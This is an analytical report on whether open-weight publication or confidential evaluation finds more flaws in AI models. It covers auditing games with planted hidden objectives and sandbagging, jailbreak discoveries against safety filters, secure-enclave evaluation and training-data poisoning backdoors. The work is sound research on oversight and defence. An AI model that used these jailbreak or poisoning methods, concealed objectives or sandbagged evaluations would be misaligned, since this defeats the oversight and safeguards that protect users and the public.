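The next table compares what someone who downloads an open-weight model gets with what a private evaluator of a closed model usually gets.

| | Downloader of open weights | Private evaluator of a closed model |
|---|---|---|
| Internals | All weights and activations | Usually none, sometimes word probabilities |
| Fine-tuning | Any method, if the downloader can afford the computing power | Sometimes, through the developer's interface |
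| Training data | Usually none | At most a general description |
| Unreleased versions | None | Often the model before release, sometimes a helpful-only version |
| Deployed safeguards | Refusals in the weights, but not the filters on the developer's servers | The model with its filters on, and sometimes with them off |
| Internal records | Only what the developer publishes | Selected test results or assurances |
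| Time | Unlimited, but only after release | Often about a week before release |

Public examiners and confidential evaluators each have advantages the other lacks. Someone who downloads a model can spend two years studying one strange activation pattern but can't interview the engineer who chose the training data. A confidential evaluator may be able to stop a dangerous release, or at least object to it, but may have to stop work just as the results become interesting.

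Some differences between levels of access are smaller than they look. A downloader who removes the refusals by fine-tuning gets something close to a helpful-only version. And a private evaluator doesn't always test the model that customers get. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, warn that a developer could submit one version for evaluation and release another. Even an honest developer may keep training the model during the 20 days. Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving every version an identifier that reveals nothing else about it. With open weights, anyone can check whether two versions are the same by comparing the files.

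### Does deeper access find more flaws?

In an auditing game, examiners search for flaws that researchers have planted in a model. The researchers can vary what the examiners see to find out how much access matters.

In 2025 researchers at Anthropic trained a model to exploit the system that scored its answers in training and to conceal this objective. They then asked four teams who didn't know what it was to investigate the model. Three teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

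This shows that people can discover an objective that a model is concealing, which was not certain beforehand, but it is very weak evidence of how often they would. If we treat the four teams as a random sample of competent teams, three successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 19% to 99%. By the formula for clean reports, a search that finds nothing would lower a 20% belief that a flaw exists to only 17% if the success rate is 19%, and to about 0.2% if it is 99%. All four teams also examined the same flaw in the same model, so adding more teams would give a more precise success rate for that flaw but would not show how well teams would do with another.

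Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* explains that human exercises stay small because people can't repeat one once they know the answer, and recruiting enough expert auditors for good statistics is nearly impossible. The company therefore gave the same exercise to AI agents that could chat with the model, search its training data and use tools for interpreting its internals. A single agent found the objective 13% of the time. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings, the rate rose to 42%.

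Four independent agents would have reached 43% if one correct answer among them had been enough, so "many" agents did about as well as four independent ones. The agents tended to fixate on early ideas, so they probably missed the same things. Combining their findings also meant picking the right answer out of the wrong ones, so the comparison slightly understates how well they did. Anthropic had developed the agents on the same exercise it tested them on, which may have inflated the results.

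The agents relied most on interpretability tools and on searching the training data. Someone who downloads a typical open-weight model can use interpretability tools but can't search the training data, and a black-box evaluator usually can't do either. On this evidence, both public scrutiny and the usual confidential review lack at least one important method.

In *AuditBench*, by contrast, the most successful tool was a black-box one. Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 models with 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering every user or quietly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, and trained them not to confess. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It then made ten guesses, and one correct guess counted as a success. The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat alone and 58% with the best tool, which used a second AI model to write many scraps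 of text. The model under investigation continued these as plain text rather than as replies in a conversation.

White-box tools helped less. They raised the average success rate from about 40% to 47% on the models where they worked best, but lowered it by three to four percentage points on models with stronger training against confessing. One tool that altered activations to make a model more honest caused some models to confess to faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time investigating these. Even when a tool produced a real clue, the agent often failed to interpret it.

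One model was biased against AI regulation. The agent found the bias in one of 16 attempts with chat alone, in eight of 16 with a tool that labels patterns in the activations, and in 15 of 16 with the text-continuation tool, which doesn't need access to the internals. An ordinary chat window doesn't allow text continuation, but a developer could offer it to evaluators without showing them the activations. Going from ordinary chat to unrestricted black-box access may help an examiner more than the further step to white-box access, and it puts fewer of the developer's secrets at risk.

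The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and a better agent might make more use of the internals. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that the gap may narrow as agents improve.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder game with human auditors. Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the research organisation FAR.AI ran it. Sandbagging means doing worse on a test than one can. One team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged on some tests, and tried to make those two hard to distinguish from the others. A second team, of three or four people, had 160 person-hours to identify the sandbaggers. They could read the models' internals but not train the models. They classified one of the five correctly, missing one sandbagger and wrongly flagging the three models that did not sandbag.

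The auditors then had another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. They caught the sandbagger they had missed, but still classified only two of the five models correctly, slightly below the 2.5 expected from random guessing. Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. It sometimes improved the other models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. That might not matter to a developer that only wants to measure the most its model can do, since this doesn't require deciding whether the model was sandbagging.

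A team of four has 160 person-hours in a normal working week, roughly the time that outside evaluators had with Claude Sonnet 4.5. As far as anyone knows, nobody had built that model to fool them, so their task was probably easier. Still, experts with a week and access to a model's internals can get most of their answers wrong. Fine-tuning, the technique that helped most, belongs to AL2, not AL3.

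Taylor and colleagues say that one team and ten models, counting five from a practice game, are too few to estimate a detection rate. The flaws were also planted. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports that results can vary a great deal with how researchers trained the flaw into the model, and that a tool that finds planted behaviour may not find behaviour that arose naturally. The games give some reason to want fine-tuning, freer prompting and training data, but they don't support a general rule that more access helps an examiner find more flaws.

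### What researchers do with open weights

Open weights allow many tests that closed models don't, but people may not run them. *The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, 2025), a CSET study, examined highly cited papers from 2019 to 2024 that mention one of eight families of open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama 2 or OpenAI's GPT-2. Of 516 different papers, 242 used the models in ways that require the weights.

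At most 516 papers in the sample used an open model, so at least 47% of those that did needed its weights. The exact share is unclear because papers that only prompted a model were left out along with papers that mentioned one but didn't use it.

Among the papers that needed the weights, 67% fine-tuned a model, 27% examined its internals, and 27% compressed it to run on cheaper hardware. Many papers did more than one of these. Of the roughly 200 papers reviewed that mention closed models, 135 had used one, and in nearly all of those the researchers had only prompted it. A targeted search found just eight papers that fine-tuned a closed model. OpenAI's fine-tuning service limited researchers to a 512-megabyte file of training data and let them see little of what changed in the model.

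Most of the work on open weights that Miller and colleagues describe had aims other than finding flaws, such as teaching models Chinese vocabulary or chemistry, or shrinking them to fit on a phone. Some of it was directly relevant. One group used a model's internals to craft images that controlled its output more than 80% of the time, including images that broke its safety guardrails. Another group, in Singapore, identified the layers of a model that matter for safety and edited them to make it more resistant to jailbreaks. Miller and colleagues don't count how many papers found a flaw, so their study is evidence that researchers use their access to the weights, but not that they use it to check models.

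The models were also fairly small, which suited the universities that contributed to nearly 90% of the papers. Most had between 7 billion and 70 billion parameters (individual weights) and could run on one specialised chip or a small group of them. Data from the main phase of training was not public for any model in the study, so researchers could not do the kind of training-data search that helped Anthropic's agents.

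Open weights also help confidential reviewers by giving them models to practise on, a benefit that a count of flaws would miss. Both *AuditBench* and the main sandbagging game used versions of Llama 3.3 70B, one of Meta's open-weight models, so the researchers could plant whatever flaws they liked and publish the altered models. An evaluator who later has one week with a closed model will do better if they have already tried the methods on an open one.

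### Deep access without publication

A developer can let someone test its model's weights thoroughly without publishing them. The three main ways to do this all aim to let the evaluator learn about the model without being able to take a copy.

The simplest way to give an evaluator white-box results without releasing the weights is an interface to the developer's own machines. The evaluator sends the developer a test, such as a probe for deception and a thousand prompts to try it on. The developer's machines run the prompts through the model, apply the probe to the activations, and return a score for each prompt. Developers already run interfaces for ordinary customers, so much of the necessary infrastructure exists.

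But the results can reveal secrets. Charnock and colleagues cite work showing that someone can infer a model's size and parts of its design from word probabilities. An evaluator with access to activations and gradients might be able to reconstruct some of the weights. Bucknall and colleagues think contracts could largely deal with the risk from word probabilities, and that software might one day recognise the systematic queries such an attack requires.

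Evaluators also need to keep their test questions secret. A developer that can read the questions can train its next model on them, and the model will get a good score without being any safer. Bucknall and colleagues compare this to Volkswagen, whose cars recognised the official emissions test and behaved differently while it was running. An AI developer wouldn't need software to recognise the test, because it usually knows when one is taking place. Some developers promise not to keep records of certain customers' queries, but an evaluator may have no way to check. OpenAI's o3 model was tested on only a "semi-private" version of ARC-AGI, a well-known benchmark, because the benchmark's makers did not want to expose the fully private questions to a company's interface.

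Bucknall and colleagues call this the problem of mutual privacy, in which each side needs information that the other wants to hide. They argue that most proposals protect only the developer. In one proposal from 2023, evaluators could run almost any test on a private model, but the developer would first have to read and approve their code, so the weights would be well protected but the test would not be protected at all.

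An evaluator that keeps its test secret from the developer also gives up the developer's help. After METR, then called ARC, tested one of Anthropic's models, Anthropic said it could have helped the evaluators find more concerning behaviour if it had known more about their approach.

A second way is to bring the evaluators to the developer. They work in the company's offices, on its computers, with temporary accounts that give them access only to the files they need. Charnock and colleagues list precautions from other industries, such as escorts, supervised reading rooms, and logs of every file a visitor opens. On-site work suits an open-ended investigation, because a visitor who sees something odd can ask an employee about it the same day. But it takes a lot of staff time, and a visitor who later works at a competitor may unintentionally pass on useful knowledge. The developer can also watch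 everything the visitors do.

The third way, a secure enclave, is meant to protect both sides. An enclave is a sealed part of a computer chip, designed so that even the machine's owner can't read what is inside. It works in four steps:

1. The developer and the evaluator agree on the program that will run the test and on what it may reveal.
2. The chip produces a signed statement of the program it is running, and each side checks this against the agreement.
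3. The developer sends in the encrypted model, and the evaluator sends in the encrypted test.
4. The enclave decrypts both, runs the test, and releases only the agreed results.

Privacy tools that are meant to let an evaluator test a model without seeing its weights, and without showing the developer the questions, are still at an early stage. Bucknall and colleagues describe a 2024 proof of concept that could only run benchmarks and that showed the evaluator the model's architecture, which many developers want to hide. Charnock and colleagues add that everyone still has to be online at the same time, and that these tools need to become more efficient before developers can rely on them for very large computations.

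Enclaves also have a problem that faster chips won't solve. They are best at running tests that both sides have settled in advance, but people who hunt for flaws rarely know beforehand what they will want to look at. Anthropic's auditing agents worked by noticing something, forming a hypothesis and checking it. An investigator in an enclave would need to see intermediate results to do that, and each result could reveal a little more about the model. Stricter limits on what the investigator can see make the enclave more like a black-box benchmark.

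A neutral intermediary who sees everything and tells each side only what it needs to know would avoid some of these technical problems. Both sides would have to trust the intermediary, and the developer would have to give up some control. Bucknall and colleagues expect that to be politically difficult. While evaluations remain voluntary, a developer that dislikes the terms can refuse them.

### Could hundreds of researchers have this access?

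Giving several hundred vetted researchers private access might combine the variety of a crowd with some things that people who download a model can't get. It would be a large step from current practice, since giving even a handful of outside evaluators white-box access to a closed model was still untried in January 2026.

The biggest problem is leaks. Suppose each researcher has a 0.1% chance per year of leaking something important, whether by malice or by losing a laptop. With six researchers, the chance of at least one leak in a year is 0.6%, but with 500 it is 39%. The 0.1% is invented, and a careful developer might get it much lower. The chance that at least one researcher finds a flaw grows with the size of the group by the same formula. The harm from a leak depends on the method of access. A researcher who uses an interface can leak a jailbreak or a fact about the model's design, but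 not weights that never left the developer's servers.

Staff time also limits how many visitors a developer can host. If one employee can look after six visitors, 500 visitors would need more than 80 employees. Extending an interface to more people takes much less work, because most of the effort goes into building it and each additional user needs little more than an account and some computing power. Common standards would save some negotiation. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that an accreditation body could approve evaluators who meet a set standard, which might spare each developer from vetting the same people again. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can already appoint independent experts to evaluate models on its behalf. Whether outsiders believe the researchers would also depend on who chooses them.

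Parts of the idea are already routine. Many paying customers have used limited fine-tuning services, and developers have at times let outsiders see word probabilities. Anthropic's October programme for security professionals shows that a company is willing to vet applicants and sort them into levels, although it lets them use a model without studying its internals.

Most of the extra researchers probably wouldn't need the internals. Someone looking for a flaw that appears only in Yoruba needs a helpful-only version, freer prompting and perhaps fine-tuning, all of which are part of AL1 or AL2. White-box work takes specialised skills and a lot of time, so a developer could reserve it for a few teams and give them months instead of a week. Giving several hundred people AL2 through an interface seems feasible. Giving them all AL3 would cost far more, and the auditing games offer little reason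 to think they would find many more flaws with it.

Such a pool would still depend on the developer's continued permission. A company can close a researcher's account or retire the model halfway through a study, but it can't take back weights that someone has already downloaded.

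## Who found the jailbreaks

Anyone with a chat window can look for jailbreaks, so amateurs and experts are easiest to compare on this kind of flaw. The best-documented jailbreaks come from academics and companies that tested open-weight models, members of the public who attacked closed ones, and government experts with private access. These groups often built on each other's work, so it is hard to decide who deserves credit.

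### From open models to closed ones

In July 2023 Andy Zou of Carnegie Mellon University and colleagues published an attack they had developed on open-weight models. A program used those models' gradients to search for text that made them comply with harmful requests. Much of that text also worked on closed models whose weights the researchers had never seen, including the ones behind ChatGPT. The researchers told the main developers about the attack before publishing it.

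A count of flaws by type of model would list this jailbreak under both closed and open models. But the researchers found it using white-box access, which they had only because other developers had published their models' weights. Companies that keep their weights private therefore get some of the benefit of public scrutiny too.

The attack probably worked on closed models too because they then relied mainly on trained refusals, as open ones did. Some developers have since added separate filters. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the filters Anthropic built and lists the 2023 attack among those the output filter mitigates. Attackers can test an attack against an open-weight model's refusals, but they have no copy of Anthropic's filters to test it against.

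Anthropic's own summary of the work, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), describes an automated test of the filters on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The company generated 10,000 jailbreak attempts, including many of the most effective known attacks, and tried them with and without the filters. The filters cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%.

Published techniques still work on closed models with weaker safeguards. In July 2026 FAR.AI, the research nonprofit that helped run the sandbagging game, split known jailbreaks into their basic parts and wrote a program to recombine them. It ran several hundred thousand prompts against four closed models and counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), $58 was enough to develop an attack on xAI's Grok 4.5 that worked in every field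 tested, and breaking Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro cost under $300. Some of the parts came from public forums, where anyone could find them in about 15 minutes.

The same program found no universal jailbreak in Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. FAR.AI estimated that an attacker using the program would have to spend more than $14,000 to find one. Public knowledge of jailbreaks still carries over from one model to another, but no longer to every closed model.

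### An invited crowd and an open one

The closest thing to a direct comparison of private and public testing comes from Anthropic's tests of its filters. The company first invited 405 people, including experienced red-teamers, to attack a prototype through the bug bounty website HackerOne. They were given ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and could earn up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that got detailed answers to all ten.

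No report answered all ten questions even at half the level of detail that an unrestricted model would give. When Sharma and colleagues required a level of detail similar to the unrestricted model's, the best attempt covered six. One participant seemed to have succeeded but had exploited a bug in the software around the filter that let through up to 128 tokens (about 100 words) after the filter had flagged the answer. This was a real flaw, and nobody could have found it by studying the model's weights.

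In February 2025 Anthropic opened a similar test to anyone who wanted to try.

| | Invited bounty | Public test |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 183 active | 339 |
| Duration | Two months | One week |
| Estimated hours | 4,720 | 3,700 |
| Average hours per person | 26 | 11 |
| Questions | Ten, on several kinds of weapon | Eight, on chemical weapons |
| Top prize | $15,000 | $20,000 |
| People who got detailed answers to every question | None | Four |
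| Universal jailbreaks | None | One |

A single universal jailbreak is very little evidence that the public did better than the experts. The public test accounted for 44% of the total hours, so if both groups had the same chance per hour of finding one, a single find would fall in the public test 44% of the time. The four people who answered every question are stronger evidence. If they succeeded independently, luck alone would put all four in the public test only about 4% of the time.

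The public's task may have been easier. It had eight questions instead of ten, all on one kind of weapon. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, and Anthropic says this feedback made success easier than it would be for a real attacker. The two groups may also have faced different versions of the filters. The prototype blocked too many harmless questions to be practical, and by February the company had a version that blocked far fewer.

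The two groups were also less different than "private" and "public" suggest. A company invited one group and the other volunteered, but both were crowds and both saw only outputs. The test therefore leaves out the deeper access that is the main argument for confidential review. The figure of 339 may also be an undercount, because it equals the number of people who passed the first question, so those who failed it seem to be missing.

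All four successes came on the sixth and seventh days. If Anthropic had closed the test after five days, it would have had a clean but wrong result from more than 300 people. The company had announced cash prizes on the third day, so either the money or the extra time may explain the late successes.

The programmer Simon Willison objected to the target because he thought a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would already show a concerning gap. By that standard, the invited group succeeded. Sharma and colleagues reply, in effect, that an untrained person who wants to make a weapon needs correct, detailed help with many steps and can't tell when an answer is wrong. That is a good reason to worry most about universal jailbreaks in this field, but it is less persuasive in fields where an attacker may want only one answer.

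Anthropic has continued to pay outsiders to attack its filters. In May 2025 it moved the participants in one bounty to a new invitation-only programme for Claude Opus 4 and offered to accept reports of certain universal jailbreaks found on public forums, according to Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*. In the tests behind *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), researchers measured effort by counting queries only from users who had more than 5% of their queries refused, because others might have joined for free access to the model.

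### What government experts found

Two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), have had much deeper access than either crowd. In September 2025, OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) and Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) described some of what the two bodies had found.

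CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks on a computer for its user. Early access helped the team understand how the system worked, and the team later attacked the released version. The team found two security flaws that looked harmless at first because other protections seemed to block them. It then combined the flaws with an attack on the AI model, which worked about half the time. An attacker could have taken control of the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

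This discovery required people who understood both conventional software security and AI models. A crowd might include such a person, but they would also have had to keep working on two flaws that seemed useless.

UK AISI began attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. It had access to helpful-only models, prototypes of the safeguards, and the written reasoning of the AI systems that monitor conversations. OpenAI switched off parts of the protection so the testers could test the rest separately. The two teams met about once a week, and UK AISI attacked the safeguards again after OpenAI strengthened them. It filed more than a dozen detailed reports. By the end, developing a universal jailbreak took sophisticated techniques and set off so many alarms that OpenAI would probably have banned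 an ordinary user who tried it.

Deep access can also reveal flaws that matter less in practice. OpenAI says that some of the failures UK AISI found would have been much harder for malicious users to reach. An examiner who can read the monitor's reasoning can see why an attack failed and adjust the next one, whereas an attacker sees only a refusal and may lose their account.

Anthropic gave both bodies unprotected models, documents about known weaknesses, and its filters' scores for each attempt. The two bodies found several universal jailbreaks. One led Anthropic to redesign its safeguards instead of just blocking that attack.

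An invited crowd found no universal jailbreak for Anthropic's filters, an open crowd found one, and two government teams found several. This is the best evidence that expert teams with deep access find more flaws, but the three groups attacked different versions of the filters, some of them early ones, and neither Anthropic nor the two governments have said how many hours the government teams spent. Both the public and the government teams succeeded with two general kinds of attack, disguised text and hidden instructions, so the experts may have been looking partly where the public had already succeeded.

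The companies supplied the details of these finds and chose what to describe. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, confirmed that the two accounts describe concrete security improvements that resulted from CAISI's work. The finds are therefore unlikely to be exaggerated, but we don't know what the companies left out.

### How long an expert needs

UK AISI also records how long its experts take to break a system. This is more useful than a count of jailbreaks because it gives some idea of how hard the next one will be to find. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on two years of tests of more than 30 systems. The institute says it found universal jailbreaks in every system whose safeguards it tested.

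The report compares how long UK AISI took to jailbreak two leading systems, released six months apart in 2024 and 2025, for requests about biological misuse. An expert needed ten minutes for the first and more than seven hours for the second, roughly 40 times as long. The second required a new jailbreak, but the expert broke the first using a publicly known weakness, so the ten minutes don't include the work of discovering it.

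The time needed to jailbreak a model also varies between companies and topics. In the recorded talk *State of Jailbreaks*, a UK AISI researcher said that the latest models might take anywhere from about 30 minutes to five hours, depending on the company, and that requests outside the best-defended topics might take about ten minutes. More capable models are not necessarily harder to jailbreak. UK AISI found that differences in general ability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in models' resistance to attacks from a public competition it ran with the safety startup Gray Swan.

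Not all newer systems have taken longer to jailbreak. In 2026 the institute developed a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours, and it worked on every harmful cybersecurity request OpenAI had provided, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The earlier seven-hour result came from a biology test, so comparing the two doesn't show that safeguards got weaker.

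UK AISI then found universal cybersecurity jailbreaks in every round of testing before GPT-5.6 launched, some within hours. The security vendor Penligent reports this from OpenAI's system card, the safety document OpenAI publishes with a model. OpenAI reproduced and mitigated the specific attacks before release, but UK AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

This result contrasts with FAR.AI's failure to find a universal jailbreak in GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model in that series. FAR.AI's program recombined known techniques and could try far more prompts than any person. UK AISI's experts could develop new techniques, and they tested versions that OpenAI had not yet repaired. Either difference could explain the results. OpenAI also ran its own automated search, which it says used more than 700,000 hours on specialised chips, equivalent to one chip running for about 80 years.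 If much of that search came before UK AISI's tests, the experts found in hours what the search had missed.

The public test of Anthropic's filters produced one universal jailbreak in 3,700 hours, about 500 times the seven hours UK AISI took. The systems, the questions and probably the access were different, so the expert's advantage could be much smaller. But it would have to be several hundred times smaller before an hour of the crowd's time was as productive as an hour of the expert's.

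### Fable 5 and the meaning of "jailbreak"

Claude Fable 5 may be an exception to UK AISI's record of breaking every system it tests. In the weeks before the model's release on 9 June 2026, UK AISI, the US government, private organisations and Anthropic staff attacked its safeguards for thousands of hours. None found a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

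Bansal reported in *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Ships Tiered Cyber Safeguards* that an outside bounty of more than 1,000 hours found none either. That result is weak evidence on its own, because at the rate of the 2025 public test, a crowd would find nothing in 1,000 hours about three times out of four.

Within three days of the release, the US government learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way around the safeguards. They had got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards that Anthropic had given to selected partners. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. The Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* gives the same reason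 for the ban.

Anthropic argued that the bypass was narrow and gave attackers nothing new. It tested eight other models, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, and all of them could write the same demonstration, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The company still trained a new filter, which blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks harmless programming requests more often. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

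Anthropic had an obvious interest in calling the jailbreak minor. But its comparison with other models is a reasonable way to judge severity, and anyone with Amazon's report could repeat it. If the comparison is right, the jailbreak that led a government to restrict a model was less serious than many that caused no public reaction.

A member of the public known as Pliny the Liberator also claimed to have broken Fable 5 soon after its launch. VPNCentral's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* reported Anthropic's reply that his examples did not prove a real jailbreak of its core safeguards. Whether this counts as a public find depends on the definition of a jailbreak, on which Pliny and Anthropic disagree.

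Anthropic is drafting a common scale for scoring jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Anthropic's proposal would score a jailbreak on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easy it is to obtain. Anthropic also opened a HackerOne programme for Fable 5 jailbreaks that might help with cyberattacks. A shared scale would make such programmes much easier to compare with private tests.

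### Jailbreaks in open-weight models

Security companies also test open-weight models and publish the results. In *Death by a Thousand Prompts*, Chang, Conley and colleagues (2025) tested eight of these models for Cisco, including ones from Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Google and OpenAI. An automated system sent each model 1,024 single prompts and held longer conversations in which it gradually pushed for forbidden content. Another AI model judged whether each attack had worked.

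Single prompts succeeded 13% of the time on average, and conversations 64%. Conversations succeeded most often against Mistral's Large-2, at 93%, and least often against Google's Gemma 3 1B, at 26%. Gemma is by far the smallest of the eight models, so some attacks may have failed because it couldn't follow them, not because it resisted them. Chang and colleagues warn that the AI judge may have counted some failed attacks as successes and some successes as failures. Cisco sells protection against such attacks.

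Cisco tested the models as black boxes, without using the weights, and could have run the same test on a closed model through an API. The study is public scrutiny of open-weight models, but it doesn't show what access to the weights adds. Like Gray Swan's scores, it measures how easily a model can be jailbroken, not how many flaws it has.

A jailbreak also matters less for an open-weight model, because an attacker can remove the refusals instead, which UK AISI says is cheap. Suppose finding a jailbreak takes seven hours and removing the refusals takes two. Making the jailbreak ten times harder to find would not slow down an attacker who chooses the faster method.

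Jailbreaks still matter in open-weight models that companies build into their own products. A bank's customers can't retrain its chatbot, so they would need a jailbreak to misuse it. Cisco's results would help the bank choose a model or decide what filters to add.

The number of known jailbreaks for an open-weight model is therefore hard to use in comparing public scrutiny with confidential review. Attackers have little reason to look for subtle jailbreaks in a model whose refusals they can remove, and researchers gain less by reporting them, so a low count may mean only that nobody needed more. Finding many jailbreaks is no great success for public scrutiny either, because fixing them all would barely slow down an attacker who has the weights.

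### What each group found

The table lists the main finds in order. "Unclear" means that there is no firm public information on the point.

| Date | Finder | What they broke | Access | Effort | Developer told first? | Fixed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Zou and colleagues | Several open and closed models | Weights of open models, outputs of closed ones | Unclear | Yes | Later filters mitigate it |
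| By January 2025 | A participant in the invited bounty | Software around Anthropic's prototype filter (closed) | Outputs | Part of 4,720 hours by 183 people | Yes | Unclear |
| February 2025 | A team in the public test | Anthropic's filters (closed) | Outputs and an automatic grader | Part of 3,700 hours by 339 people | Yes | Not during the test |
| May–August 2025 | UK AISI | Safeguards of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 (closed) | Helpful-only models, prototypes, monitors' reasoning | About three months | Yes | At least some flaws |
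| July 2025 | CAISI | ChatGPT Agent (closed) | Early access, then the released product | Unclear | Yes | Within one business day |
| By September 2025 | CAISI and UK AISI | Anthropic's filters (closed) | Unprotected models, filter scores, internal documents | Unclear | Yes | Some flaws, with work continuing on others |
| November 2025 | Cisco | Eight open-weight models | Outputs | 1,024 prompts per model, plus conversations | Unclear | Not in existing copies |
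| 2026 | UK AISI | GPT-5.5 (closed) | Private testing | Six hours | Yes | UK AISI couldn't verify the final version |
| June 2026 | Amazon researchers | Fable 5 (closed) | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Blocked in over 99% of cases |
| Mid-2026 | UK AISI | GPT-5.6 (closed) | Private testing before launch | Some within hours | Yes | The specific attacks |
| July 2026 | FAR.AI | Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro (closed) | Outputs | $58 and under $300 | Unclear | Unclear |

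Confidential review has a better record than public scrutiny on well-defended closed models. Government experts found most of the known universal jailbreaks in these systems, often within hours and usually early enough for the developer to fix them before release. The public found one in Anthropic's filters after thousands of hours. The public also supplied many of the techniques that experts and automated tools now start from, though the table has no separate row for these.

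Only the earliest find in the table clearly depended on having a model's weights, though that one attack affected several companies' models at once. Helpful-only models, filter scores and regular contact with the developer's engineers seem to have helped the government teams most, and a developer can provide all of these without publishing anything.

The rows can't be added up because the finders defined a jailbreak differently. Anthropic's public test required one jailbreak to work on all eight questions, FAR.AI required success on three-quarters of requests in a field, and UK AISI looks for answers nearly as accurate as those of an unprotected model. The effort behind several of the most important finds is also unclear, so nobody can calculate how many hours each group needed per jailbreak.

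The public probably found a larger share than the record shows. Longpre (2025), in *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough*, says that people who find a flaw in an AI system tend to post it on social media, email one company, or keep it to themselves because they don't know where to report it. Only the social media posts reliably leave a public trace. Government testers, by contrast, can report directly to the developer, which may later write about their work.

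A fair trial would give an expert team and an open crowd the same model, questions and grader, and would record the hours each group spent. Anthropic's two tests came close to this, and a developer could run a fair trial for little more than the public test's $55,000 in prizes.

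## Who found backdoors and hidden behaviour

Backdoors are harder to find than jailbreaks. Anyone who tries a jailbreak can see immediately whether it worked, but ordinary users are unlikely to type a backdoor's trigger by chance. Examiners who have the weights can look for traces of the trigger inside the model, so publishing the weights should help more with finding backdoors than it did with jailbreaks.

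People use the word "backdoor" for three different problems. The crudest is malicious code in a downloaded file. Some file formats for AI models can hold code that runs when someone opens the file, even if the model itself is harmless. Like the xz backdoor, this is an attack on ordinary software, and malware scanners can look for it. Security companies have found such files on Hugging Face. Formats that store only numbers prevent most such attacks.

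A trigger planted in the weights is much harder to find, because no single number in the file looks suspicious. Researchers have planted many such triggers and found a good share of them. Nobody appears to have confirmed a deliberately planted trigger in a widely used model, which could mean that attackers rarely plant them or that their triggers are still hidden.

A model can also respond badly to particular words even though nobody intended it to. For example, a security company reported that DeepSeek's R1 wrote less secure code when a request mentioned topics the Chinese government considers sensitive.

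### Planting a trigger from outside

An attacker outside the developer can try to plant a trigger by publishing poisoned documents on the public web. Developers train models on text from the web, so some of those documents may end up in the training data. Researchers used to assume that the attacker would need to control a fixed share of the data, which would make large models very hard to poison.

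In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested for UK AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute whether larger models take more poisoned documents to backdoor. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document began with normal text, followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish. With 250 documents, models of every size learned to write gibberish after the trigger and otherwise wrote normally. With 100, the attack failed. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the attack didn't require more poisoned documents.

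For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Someone who has the weights but not the training data can't search for those documents and has to look for their effects in the model. Most confidential reviewers can't search for them either. Even the highest access level that Charnock and colleagues propose includes only a breakdown of the training data, which would not reveal 250 documents. The developer's own staff can search the full text but may not know what to search for, so even an honest developer may not know that its model has a backdoor.

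The study doesn't show that anyone could do serious damage this way. Souly and colleagues chose gibberish because it is easy to measure, and they didn't test whether the backdoor would survive the safety training that developers normally do afterwards. In a smaller experiment, they planted a trigger that made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened it. But they also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and, through OpenAI's service, GPT-3.5 Turbo to comply with harmful requests when a trigger appeared. The number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the data.

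### Two public trigger hunts

*Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest to find triggers in five 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2. The organisers had trained each version to refuse harmful requests unless a secret trigger string followed them. Twelve teams submitted valid entries, with one guess for each model. A separate AI model scored how safe the answers were, and the organisers added up the average scores for the five models. The total was 12.0 with no trigger and −37.7 with the real triggers.

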